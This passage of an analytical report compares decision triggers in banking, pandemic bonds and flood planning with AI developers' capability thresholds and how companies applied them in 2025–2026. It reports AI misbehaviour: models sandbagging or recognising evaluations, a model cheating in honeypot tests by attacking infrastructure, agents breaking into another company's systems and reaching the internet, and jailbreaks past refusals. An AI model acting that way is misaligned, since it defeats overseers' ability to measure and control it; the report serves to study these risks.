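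In 2011, GAO recommended that supervisors consider additional triggers that do not depend on capital. The supervisors considered the idea but did not adopt it. GAO took the proposal to Congress in 2024, and Congress had not acted on it by February 2026. The capital measure is still in use, although people have known since the 1990s that it lags.

### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

After the Ebola epidemic of 2014 in West Africa, the World Bank set up a facility to get money quickly to the poorest countries in an outbreak. In 2017 it arranged up to $425 million of insurance, mostly by selling bonds. Investors received high interest and would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met certain conditions. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus:

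- at least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began;
- the outbreak had reached 250 cases, and 250 people had died in countries eligible to borrow from the Bank;
- at least two countries had 20 or more deaths each;
- more than 20% of the cases were confirmed;
- cases in those countries were growing exponentially.

Growth was the last condition to be met. An outside firm, AIR Worldwide, calculated growth over two-week periods and first found it high enough in the period ending April 13, 2020. The firm reported on April 17 that the outbreak met every condition, five weeks after the World Health Organization (WHO) had called it a pandemic. Ten days later the facility divided $195.84 million among 64 countries, which had received all the money by the end of September.

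The Bank points out that the poorest countries had only 0.62% of the world's reported cases when the conditions were met, which suggests the money came early for them. That is partly fair, since the virus did reach many of them late. But countries that do little testing report few cases, so the low figure may reflect a lack of testing more than a lack of infections.

The bonds had already failed to pay in a case closer to their original purpose. Financial Advisor reported that by August 2019, Ebola had killed more than 1,800 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo within a year, while investors were still collecting interest. The bonds could not pay out until 20 people had died in a neighbouring country. An investor quoted in BusinessLIVE's *Complex triggering mechanism of ‘Ebola bonds’ slows ability to stem outbreak* (2019) defended that condition as a protection against misuse of the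 fund, and argued that the epidemic had local, non-medical causes and might not spread globally. This defence makes sense if the bonds were insurance against a pandemic, but if they were meant to prevent one, the condition delayed payment until containment had already failed.

Delay is expensive in an epidemic. The Center for Global Development, a research organisation, cites WHO estimates that an effective response to Ebola in 2014 would have cost $5 million in the first month and $490 million four months later. The facility also had a separate pot of cash, which its steering body could release at its discretion. That pot paid out $61.4 million for two Ebola outbreaks in Congo in 2018 and 2019. Transfers took only days after approval, so discretion was faster than the rule in this case.

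The payout conditions were strict because investors had to accept them. GlobalCapital's *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet* quotes Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, who wrote that designers made the bonds attractive by making a payout less likely. *Consider inequality*, an article on the effects of the coronavirus, reports that only two outbreaks since 2006 would have met the conditions. According to Euromoney's *Saving the world, one bond at a time*, the Bank had estimated that the facility would have released about $100 million by July 2014 if it had existed then. So the rule seems to have suited the epidemic that inspired it, which spread through several countries, but not the next one, which stayed almost entirely in Congo.

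Donors paid $107.2 million in premiums and did not lose money on the arrangement. But the Bank let the insurance expire in July 2020 and closed the facility the next year. In *The devil's in the detail*, Tacheva, Brown and colleagues (2025) reviewed the facility and three other schemes for financing vaccines and outbreak response. They concluded that flaws in design and use had kept all four from delivering what their backers promised.

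### The Thames Estuary plan

London's flood defences, including the Thames Barrier, will eventually be too low for the rising sea. Nobody knows when, and building too early or too high could waste billions of pounds. The Environment Agency's 2012 plan therefore uses adaptive pathways. Planners set out several possible sequences of works, identify the conditions under which each stage would no longer be enough, and watch for signs that those conditions are approaching.

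The agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, peak river flow, the state of the defences and how much has been built on the flood plain. It reviews them every five years and the whole plan every ten. A worrying reading prompts planners to ask whether a decision should come sooner, but construction still needs ministers' approval and funding.

The central calculation is when to decide, given how long a new barrier takes to plan and build. Suppose that the present defences will be inadequate once the sea has risen by 90 centimetres, that it is rising by one centimetre a year, and that a new barrier takes 30 years. The decision is then due when the rise reaches 60 centimetres. If the sea starts rising by 1.5 centimetres a year, the decision is due at 45. The remaining 30 or 45 centimetres are an early-warning margin, the gap between the trigger level and the level at which harm becomes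 possible. Planners have to widen this margin when the threat speeds up, so a permanently fixed threshold would have failed here.

The barrier's closures in the winter of 2013–14 show why the plan leaves room for judgement. Frequent closures leave less time for maintenance, and engineers become concerned at about 50 a year. The barrier closed 50 times that winter, so an automatic rule might have started work on a replacement. But 41 of those closures were to hold back the tide so that a swollen river could drain, and the agency can reduce closures of that kind by accepting more river flooding upstream. Only nine were against high tides from the sea, for which new defences would be the only remedy.

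After its ten-year review, the agency published a revised plan in 2023. It brought forward the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050 and called for a decision by 2040 on what should follow the barrier. The monitoring and reviews have therefore changed the timetable, which is more than most horizon scans achieve. But the expensive decisions are still to come, and it is too early to tell whether a government will make them on time. The sea also rises slowly enough to leave decades for deliberation, whereas a bank supervisor or an aid agency using the same method would often still be reviewing the indicators when the crisis arrived.

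### Why some triggers worked better than others

The most important difference between these triggers is whether the measure changes before the harm begins. A river forecast does, while bank capital, deaths in a second country and the UN's famine criteria all record damage that has already begun. The notice also has to be long enough for the response. Five days was enough in Bangladesh because sending cash by telephone takes about three, and because preparations had already begun after an earlier, less certain forecast. Two quarters was too little for a bank that had to find new investors during a financial crisis.

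Good forecasts are not available everywhere. Pople and colleagues attribute the accuracy of Bangladesh's flood forecasts to decades of investment and to favourable geography, since the water takes days to come down a very large river. Where no single indicator gives reliable early warning, the alternative is to act on a combination of weaker ones, as in GAO's model, and accept more mistakes.

Money and authority arranged in advance explain much of the contrast between Somalia and Bangladesh, although war and the scale of the famine made Somalia a far harder case. In Bangladesh, nobody had to appeal for money after the forecast because the fund had already agreed to pay. Similarly, American supervisors had the legal power to close a bank without a new law. But having the money ready does not make up for a bad trigger. The pandemic bonds paid late even though investors' cash was set aside from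 2017 and an outside firm ruled on whether the conditions had been met.

How early a trigger can be set also depends on who bears the cost of a false alarm. If the flood in Bangladesh had not come, poor families would still have spent the money on food, so the cost of acting, in the terms of the cost-loss rule, was low enough for the agencies to act on a forecast. Bond investors stood to lose their capital in a false alarm, so they demanded conditions that made one very unlikely. Banks fall in between. GAO warns that a more sensitive trigger would force some healthy banks into costly and unnecessary measures, while a less sensitive one would miss banks in real trouble. One way to ease this trade-off is to attach only a small step to the first, least certain signal, as was done with the telephone calls of July 4. American banking law also begins with a mild step, but all its stages depend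 on the same late indicator, so many banks went through them almost at once or skipped the first.

The last difference is how easily the people affected can influence the measurement that sets off the trigger. Households in Bangladesh could not change a forecast of the Jamuna, but banks report their own figures each quarter and have some discretion over when to recognise a loss. GAO did not estimate how much this discretion delayed the trigger, but some of the experts it surveyed wanted accounting rules that rely more on market prices, which a bank cannot set.

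Adding measures makes a rule harder to game, because a bank would have to disguise its bad loans and its funding as well as its capital. But how the measures are combined matters a great deal. Any one of GAO's proposed triggers would be enough to require action, so each addition would make the rule more sensitive. The pandemic bonds paid out only if every condition was met at once, so adding conditions delayed payment and made it less likely.

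## How AI capability thresholds are written and measured

Aid workers in Bangladesh could act on a forecast of a river's height, and American bank supervisors at least had an agreed ratio to watch. AI developers have no comparable number for a model's ability to help someone build a biological weapon. They describe the ability in words, run tests that approximate it, and then judge whether the results fit the description. Each step can introduce errors, even when a company intends to keep its promise.

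### The parts of an if-then commitment

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments in 2023, described the general scheme in a September 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. He calls the capability that makes the safeguards necessary a "tripwire". His main example is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon.

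The developer could then release the model only in a form that reliably kept determined users from getting such advice. This is difficult because users can often "jailbreak" a model by finding wording that gets it to ignore its rules. The developer would also have to stop terrorists from stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because anyone who has them can undo its training to refuse. A developer that could not do both should not release the model or even store it.

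The scheme appeals partly because people who disagree about the future can still accept it. Those who expect dangerous models next year get a promise that safeguards will be ready in time, while those who doubt such models will ever exist have to accept little more than the cost of testing.

A complete commitment has to settle seven things:

1. Capability: what the model would have to be able to do.
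2. Test: how the developer finds out whether it can.
3. Early-warning margin: how far short of the dangerous level the developer acts.
4. Safeguards: what the developer must then have in place.
5. Decision: who judges whether the model has the capability and whether the safeguards are good enough.
6. Pause: what stops until they are.
7. Exceptions: when the developer may depart from all this.

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes criteria for choosing the capability. It should be one that might emerge fairly soon, with at least a nontrivial chance of leading to a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of leading to one costing more than $10 billion. The safeguards should be hard to build, because a developer can adopt easy ones straight away. The description should be definite enough for someone to design a test from it.

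These criteria exclude many capabilities. An AI model that was very good at fraud would probably not qualify, because banks would improve their defences after the first incidents, before the losses became catastrophic. Karnofsky listed six candidates, including helping amateurs make biological weapons, finding software flaws much faster, and automating AI research. He observed that the companies had published their thresholds without explaining how they chose them. His own list is tentative, and he presents it as a way to start the argument.

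When he wrote, three companies had detailed frameworks and sixteen had announced that they would publish one. Many more companies now have a framework, but some of the promises have become looser. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but Anthropic narrowed that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

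### Three companies' commitments compared

The table below uses the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Google DeepMind's equivalent is its Frontier Safety Framework. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) introduced the third version, which the company updated in April 2026.

| Part | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
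| Capability | Known chemical or biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | "High" and "Critical" levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | "Critical Capability Levels" in several areas, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons |
| Test | None fixed in advance; staff weigh all the evidence | Automated tests with scores set beforehand, then expert studies if needed | "Early warning" evaluations |
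| Early-warning margin | No fixed size since 2024 | No fixed size; work on safeguards starts when a model seems likely to cross | Tests should give warning before a model reaches a critical level |
| Safeguards | Filters, access controls and security for known weapons; broader plans for the rest | Listed for High; not yet specified for Critical | Security and deployment measures |
| Decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies |
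| Pause | Promised only in certain competitive situations | Release at High; further development at Critical | Further deployment or development |
| Exceptions | The promise ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead | Weaker safeguards if a rival releases a similar model without comparable ones | Additional protocols can take the place of a pause |

As written, OpenAI's framework is the closest of the three to a trigger. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit attacks software through a flaw its makers do not yet know about. A model also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a goal. OpenAI must then halt further development until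 it has specified adequate safeguards.

The definition is precise by the standards of the field, but evaluators still have to decide how many systems are "many" and which ones count as "hardened". The condition for ending the halt is also weaker than it first looks, because OpenAI itself writes the safeguards it has to specify. The framework separately requires that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted on an internet forum, objects that OpenAI does not state how sure it must be that the safeguards meet this requirement, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

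OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff from across the company, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate appoints its members and makes the final decision, with or without the group's advice. The board may reverse that decision, but nobody else has to agree before a model is released. By contrast, an American bank supervisor needs a second agency's agreement to keep a critically weak bank open.

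Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide together whether to go ahead. If their case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, must also approve it. This extra check is sensible because almost any company with rivals can make that argument.

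Anthropic's policy promises delay in two situations. Anthropic must have a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and either a clear lead or competitors with strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. It can also pause at its own discretion at other times. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, the company announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

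Karnofsky noted in 2024 that DeepMind's first framework let the company choose safeguards case by case rather than matching particular safeguards to particular capability levels. The third version added harmful manipulation to the risks covered. Flynn and colleagues also describe reviews of a safety case, a structured argument that a model's risks are acceptable, before DeepMind releases a model that has reached a critical level. DeepMind had originally promised either to put work on hold or to add protocols such as more precise early-warning tests, so it could have kept the promise without pausing anything.

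OpenAI also allows exceptions in response to competitors. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously refused to release any model above "medium risk", and would now consider releasing even a "critical" one if a rival had released something similar. Dropping the "medium" limit was a smaller change than it sounds, because that limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. OpenAI may weaken its requirements in response to a rival only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI announces the change, and its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's. OpenAI itself judges whether the first and last conditions hold.

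All three texts keep changing. OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. But according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was still rewriting the framework in August 2026 when it judged that a model called Astra might have reached that level. The company has since put more emphasis on the period before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sorts safeguards by stage, from containment during research to protection against misuse after release.

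### Putting an ability into words

Anthropic's threshold for automated research has been particularly hard to define. A model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost would cross it. A doubling in the pace of AI progress would also cross it, if automation were a plausible main cause. In the policy's example, more computing power and better algorithms together bring a ninefold gain in a normal year. At double the pace, one year would bring two years' gains, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

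Anthropic clarified the wording in April 2026, after readers pointed out that it could also mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is a much lower bar. In July it revised the definition again to exclude cases where AI tools make research dramatically faster but other causes slow it by as much, leaving overall progress level. Its reasoning was that the threshold should mark the start of runaway acceleration. The revision may well be right, but it means that AI could be doing most of the research work without anyone crossing the threshold.

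On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in a share prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. In a system card, a safety document dated the day before, it had concluded with some uncertainty that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since the system card covers a single model and the prospectus covers the direction of the company's research. The policy allows for this by counting a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects.

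Counting expected progress makes the threshold more useful as a warning. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement has two alternative tests, and OpenAI calls one of them a lagging indicator. That test requires the company to make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. After three months, it would have made about 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate. Like bank capital, this measure confirms a change that is well under way. The other test, an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, could give earlier notice, but somebody has to judge when an agent qualifies.

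### From a score to a finding

OpenAI gives the clearest account of how a test result becomes a decision. Before releasing a model that might reach a threshold, staff run automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that suggests the model may have the capability. They put the scores and any doubts about the tests into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can either decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts.

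The group makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence and can depart from what the score indicates. OpenAI therefore fixes the number in advance, but not how the group gets from that number to a finding. A stock exchange needs no such judgment to establish that prices have fallen 20%, but its task is easier because a share index measures exactly what the exchange cares about, while a test score is a less exact measure of what concerns OpenAI.

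A benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a scoring method, is a proxy for the ability that matters. Evaluators cannot directly test whether a model could help someone kill thousands of people, so they ask it questions about biology. Most of these tests are deliberately easier than the dangerous task. A model that cannot explain why a cell culture died is unlikely to be able to guide an amateur through making a weapon, so a low score is good evidence that the risk is low. A high score shows only that the model has one of the abilities a weapon-maker would need.

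Testing works well while models are weak, because their failures are evidence that the risk is low. Once models answer nearly everything correctly, the test is saturated, and evaluators lose that evidence without gaining evidence that the risk is high. Two models that both score 98% may differ greatly in how much they could help an attacker. Karnofsky foresaw this in 2024 and proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run within about a year. In one such test, a model would guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon. If the model succeeded, evaluators would have no harder test left, and he thinks the developer should assume that the model may well be dangerous.

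OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, which happens when a model has already seen a test's answers in its training data and so looks more capable than it is. The company therefore built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

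Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke into both. This test closely matched the wording of the threshold. Cybersecurity is unusual because evaluators can let a model attack a copy of the real target. Evaluators of biological risk have to use tests that are much less like the real threat.

### Scores that are too low

A test can also miss an ability that the model has. Results depend heavily on elicitation, the evaluators' term for the effort to bring out a model's best performance. A model that solves a task in one of every ten attempts scores 10% if it gets a single try, but an attacker who can make ten independent attempts and recognise a success has about a 65% chance of getting at least one. Letting a model reason step by step, or giving it better software tools, can raise its performance further.

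Anthropic (2026) includes in its public log of policy changes a self-review from October 2024, which found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or prompting the model to reason before it answers. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models. OpenAI tests versions of its models that rarely refuse, with the best tools available, and still treats any single result as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do.

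The usual protection against underestimates is an early-warning margin. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for tests that would give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective computing power away from the dangerous level. Effective computing power is a measure that combines more computing with better algorithms. Anthropic admitted in its self-review that its evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that existing techniques could not predict it with confidence. It replaced the figure with a general requirement to estimate informally how further progress would affect a model's abilities.

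Thames planners can estimate how many years of warning a given sea level gives them, because they know roughly how fast the sea is rising and how high the defences are. AI evaluators can't yet make a similar estimate from test scores. If a model scores 60% on a biology test, nobody knows at what score it would become dangerous, or whether its successor will reach that score in two months or two years. Anthropic was probably right to drop a number it could not measure, but an informal estimate is much easier to adjust when a release is due.

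A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. OpenAI calls it sandbagging when a model's responses to an evaluation differ significantly from its performance in real use. Its framework calls for either a test that overcomes this or a conservative estimate of what the model can do. That estimate is hard to make because a score the model has deliberately lowered gives little information about its true ability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may be aware of being evaluated more often than the company believes.

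The same suspicion can make a model look better behaved. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI built "honeypot" tests. These give a model a nearly impossible task and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra may be more likely to stay within its limits, as other tests suggest, but a model that recognised the trap would get the same perfect result.

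Weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance both make a model look safer than it is, while memorised answers make it look more dangerous. Evaluators cannot assume these errors cancel out. As models improve, they are likely to get better at noticing tests, which would make low scores weaker evidence of safety.

### Biology and the 153 novices

Biological weapons were among the first risks that companies tested for, and they show how far a finding can remain from the scores. Anthropic's lower threshold concerns models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. Karnofsky describes the experiment that would settle the matter. Researchers would give ordinary people some money, basic equipment and an AI model, tell them to produce and release a weapon, and compare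 them with a group that had no model. Nobody can run it, so evaluators have to work with substitutes:

- laboratory work on a harmless organism that poses similar difficulties;
- an experiment in which a human expert plays the part of a future AI model, to find out which steps people need help with;
- written questions, which are quick and cheap and by far the most common.

Models now do very well on the written questions. Anthropic called the result a "zone of ambiguity" when it explained its rewritten policy in February 2026. Its models passed so many of the quick tests that it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high, and better evidence would have to come from a laboratory.

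*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the AI models of the time. Both groups worked in a physical laboratory on tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic material.

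| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core set of tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The AI models made no significant difference to completing the core tasks. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, but chance could explain each difference. The researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models could therefore have made success about a quarter less likely or more than twice as likely.

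The trial is strong evidence against the view that mid-2025 models could turn most novices into competent virologists. It provides much less evidence about smaller effects, because so few people finished. The percentages in the first row represent four people who finished with AI and five who finished without it. By a standard calculation, these results are compatible with AI help having cut the completion rate by three-quarters or almost tripled it, and an increase that large would matter a great deal to a government worried about a rare attacker.

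The result also shows how much a written test can leave out. In the AI Security Institute's study, frontier models had greatly improved non-experts' odds of writing a feasible virus protocol. Following a protocol takes steady hands, practice and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong, and a chatbot could not supply much of that in 2025. However, the two studies used different people, tasks and models, so the gap between their results does not cleanly measure how much harder it is to carry out a protocol than to write one.

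Newer models had appeared by the time the trial ended, and when the results came out the following February, Anthropic was already publishing a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. This delay matters more when the result is reassuring than when it is alarming. If the 2025 models had helped novices a lot, their successors would almost certainly do so too, but later models may help a lot even though the 2025 models did not. Evidence that a model is safe therefore goes out of date quickly, and the most realistic tests take the longest to run.

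### From "has crossed" to "cannot rule out"

Companies that cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold still have to decide what to do with it. The first version of Anthropic's policy relied on tests specified in advance. From October 2024, staff instead had to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from the threshold. This changed the default under uncertainty from release with ordinary safeguards to stronger safeguards.

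OpenAI applied the same standard in August 2026, when *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI concluded that the model had. The Preparedness Framework calls for extreme caution with any model that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical, but it does not list "cannot rule out" among the findings that the Safety Advisory Group can make, so OpenAI was more careful than the framework strictly required.

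The main argument for the new standard is that it gives developers a reason to pay for better evaluations. When a developer has to act only if a test proves danger, it benefits from poor tests because they find nothing. Under the new standard, it must act unless it can show that the model is safe, so a poor test leaves it paying for safeguards it might not need. The incentive is weaker than it would be under an outside regulator, because the company also judges its own evidence and can rule out a risk on weak grounds.

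Acting under uncertainty produces false alarms. Suppose evaluators think each of ten models has a 20% chance of having a dangerous capability. A company that adds extra safeguards only when a model probably has the capability would add none, and would release about two dangerous models without them. A company that adds them unless the chance is below 5% would add them to all ten models, about eight of them unnecessarily.

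Whether that is too many depends on how the company responds. If safeguards cost 1 for each model and a dangerous model without them causes an average loss of 20, protecting all ten costs 10 and saves about 40. If the company instead halts development, at a cost of 10 each time, ten halts cost 100 and save the same 40. The cost-loss rule puts the cut-off at 5% for the safeguards and 50% for the halt. "Cannot rule out" is therefore a good standard for adding filters or tightening security, but a company needs stronger evidence, or a much larger possible loss, to justify stopping work. In practice, both the loss and the cost are guesses, and neither company has published the probability below which it would consider a risk ruled out.

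Much of the harm from false alarms falls on users. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Biology filters can similarly hinder vaccine researchers. These disruptions are mostly small and reversible, and a company can reduce them by giving trusted users wider access.

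A harder problem arises if developers can never rule out the danger again. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already decided not to rely on that judgement alone, and had committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This cautious response spared Anthropic from arguing over whether each model was just above or just below the threshold.

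It also made the threshold less important. Anthropic's current policy goes further by requiring a general Risk Report every three to six months, whatever the models can do. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, calls these reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on the company's own reporting. A developer cannot use a threshold to decide when to change course if every new model might have crossed it, and a regular report leaves that decision to the people who read it.

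## What happened when AI thresholds were reached

Between May 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced several times that a model had reached one of their capability thresholds, or that they could not rule this out. Both companies also paused work for other reasons, usually because AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had done something nobody had authorised. The companies made all these decisions themselves, and most of the evidence about the decisions comes from their own announcements.

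| Date | Signal | Written rule | What the company did | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 met its biological weapons threshold | Stronger safeguards | Released the model with them | The rule |
| July 2025 | OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology | Safeguards before release | Released it with them | The rule |
| February 2026 | OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity | Safeguards before release | Added safeguards | The rule |
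| July–August 2026 | OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems | No capability threshold involved | Paused some training for two weeks | The incident |
| August 7, 2026 | OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity | At Critical, halt development until adequate safeguards are specified | Within a day, paused Astra work that fell short of new security requirements | The rule, made more urgent by the incident |
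| September 20, 2026 | An OpenAI agent got onto the internet | No capability threshold involved | Stopped the training run, then announced a much wider pause five days later | The incident |
| November 10, 2026 | Anthropic expected the pace of AI progress to double | Plans for monitoring, security and reporting | Said it was evaluating the implications | No pause announced |
| November 30, 2026 | Anthropic judged its safeguards not good enough for its next model | None that clearly required a delay | Announced a training delay of at least six weeks | The company's discretion |

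### Safeguards for biology and cybersecurity

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards that its policy required for models able to help people make biological weapons. These safeguards included filters for dangerous requests and better protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic had not established that the model could give such help, but the policy required the safeguards because the company could not rule it out. Anthropic had built them beforehand, so it could follow the policy and still release the model.

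OpenAI prepared in a similar way. In June 2025, as its models approached the High level in biology, it set out how it was strengthening its safeguards. The next month it released ChatGPT agent, which can use a web browser and other software, and as a precaution treated it as having reached that level. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026.

The written rules probably brought these safeguards forward, since no incident had forced the companies to act. But the rules only called for additions to products that were about to go on sale, so this did not show whether a company would hold a product back.

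Adopted safeguards can also fail. According to a blogger's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous material. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and it raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

### Astra

On the night of August 6, 2026, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day. The announcement does not name the person who made the decision, which the company's framework assigns to the chief executive or a delegate.

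OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limited network access. It also began using software tools to monitor every use of Astra, having previously concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* says the framework required the slowdown, and quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had told the administration voluntarily.

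The new monitoring system also includes a trigger, which OpenAI explained on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). If the system finds that a model has probably broken through a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity. Pausing is therefore the default, and the burden of proof is on whoever wants to continue. Monitoring requires substantial computing power, which OpenAI estimates at about 20% on top of what the monitored work uses.

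OpenAI continued work that met the new requirements, which was consistent with the framework because it had not yet found that Astra was Critical. On August 28, it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra that it had been holding back. On September 1, it announced that Astra was Critical and, in the same statement, that its safeguards were good enough for release. The confirmation did not stop any work, because by then OpenAI had already decided that the rule's condition for continuing was met.

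OpenAI deserves some credit for this sequence, because it acted on a suspicion and had 25 days to strengthen its safeguards before it announced a firm finding. But outsiders could not examine those safeguards before OpenAI declared them sufficient, and the company promised fuller test results only for the launch.

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests in tests with jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor. About one request in twelve therefore got past the model's own refusals. OpenAI relies on separate filters and account monitoring to catch the rest, but its announcement gave no success rate for all these layers together. OpenAI initially restricted Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later.

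The threshold was only one of OpenAI's reasons for slowing down that summer. On August 18, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It cited both the evidence about Astra and the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026).

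The dates suggest that the Hugging Face incident mattered more than the threshold for the two-week pause. OpenAI wrote about the pause in the past tense on August 18. If it was over by then, it had begun by August 4, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. OpenAI's September statement also described the pause as following the incident. The threshold does explain the extra controls on Astra, and perhaps part of the longer hold on the largest training run.

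### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's research threshold concerns the pace of progress across the whole company, which is much harder to test than one model's skill at attacking software.

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic published a Risk Report on its models as of July 15. The company said it had not reached the threshold but was "less confident in this assessment" than before, SiliconANGLE reported. Its best tests had become too easy for the models. Anthropic also had an internal model, Model 2, that appeared more powerful than its best product. It did not plan to release Model 2 but was not slowing development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

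Anthropic's public report put the acceleration from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, which Anthropic showed to METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that exceeding a factor of two overall "seems plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

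The public statement was literally true, but the estimate was far too uncertain for a gap of 0.03 to mean anything. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

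In October, METR also estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving, using data and interviews Anthropic had provided since August. Most of its team thought the models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. A composite of many benchmarks gave a factor of 1.9, but this ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed.

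METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase. If progress had doubled, AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8. This is enough to meet the second part of Anthropic's definition, which requires only that automation could plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling.

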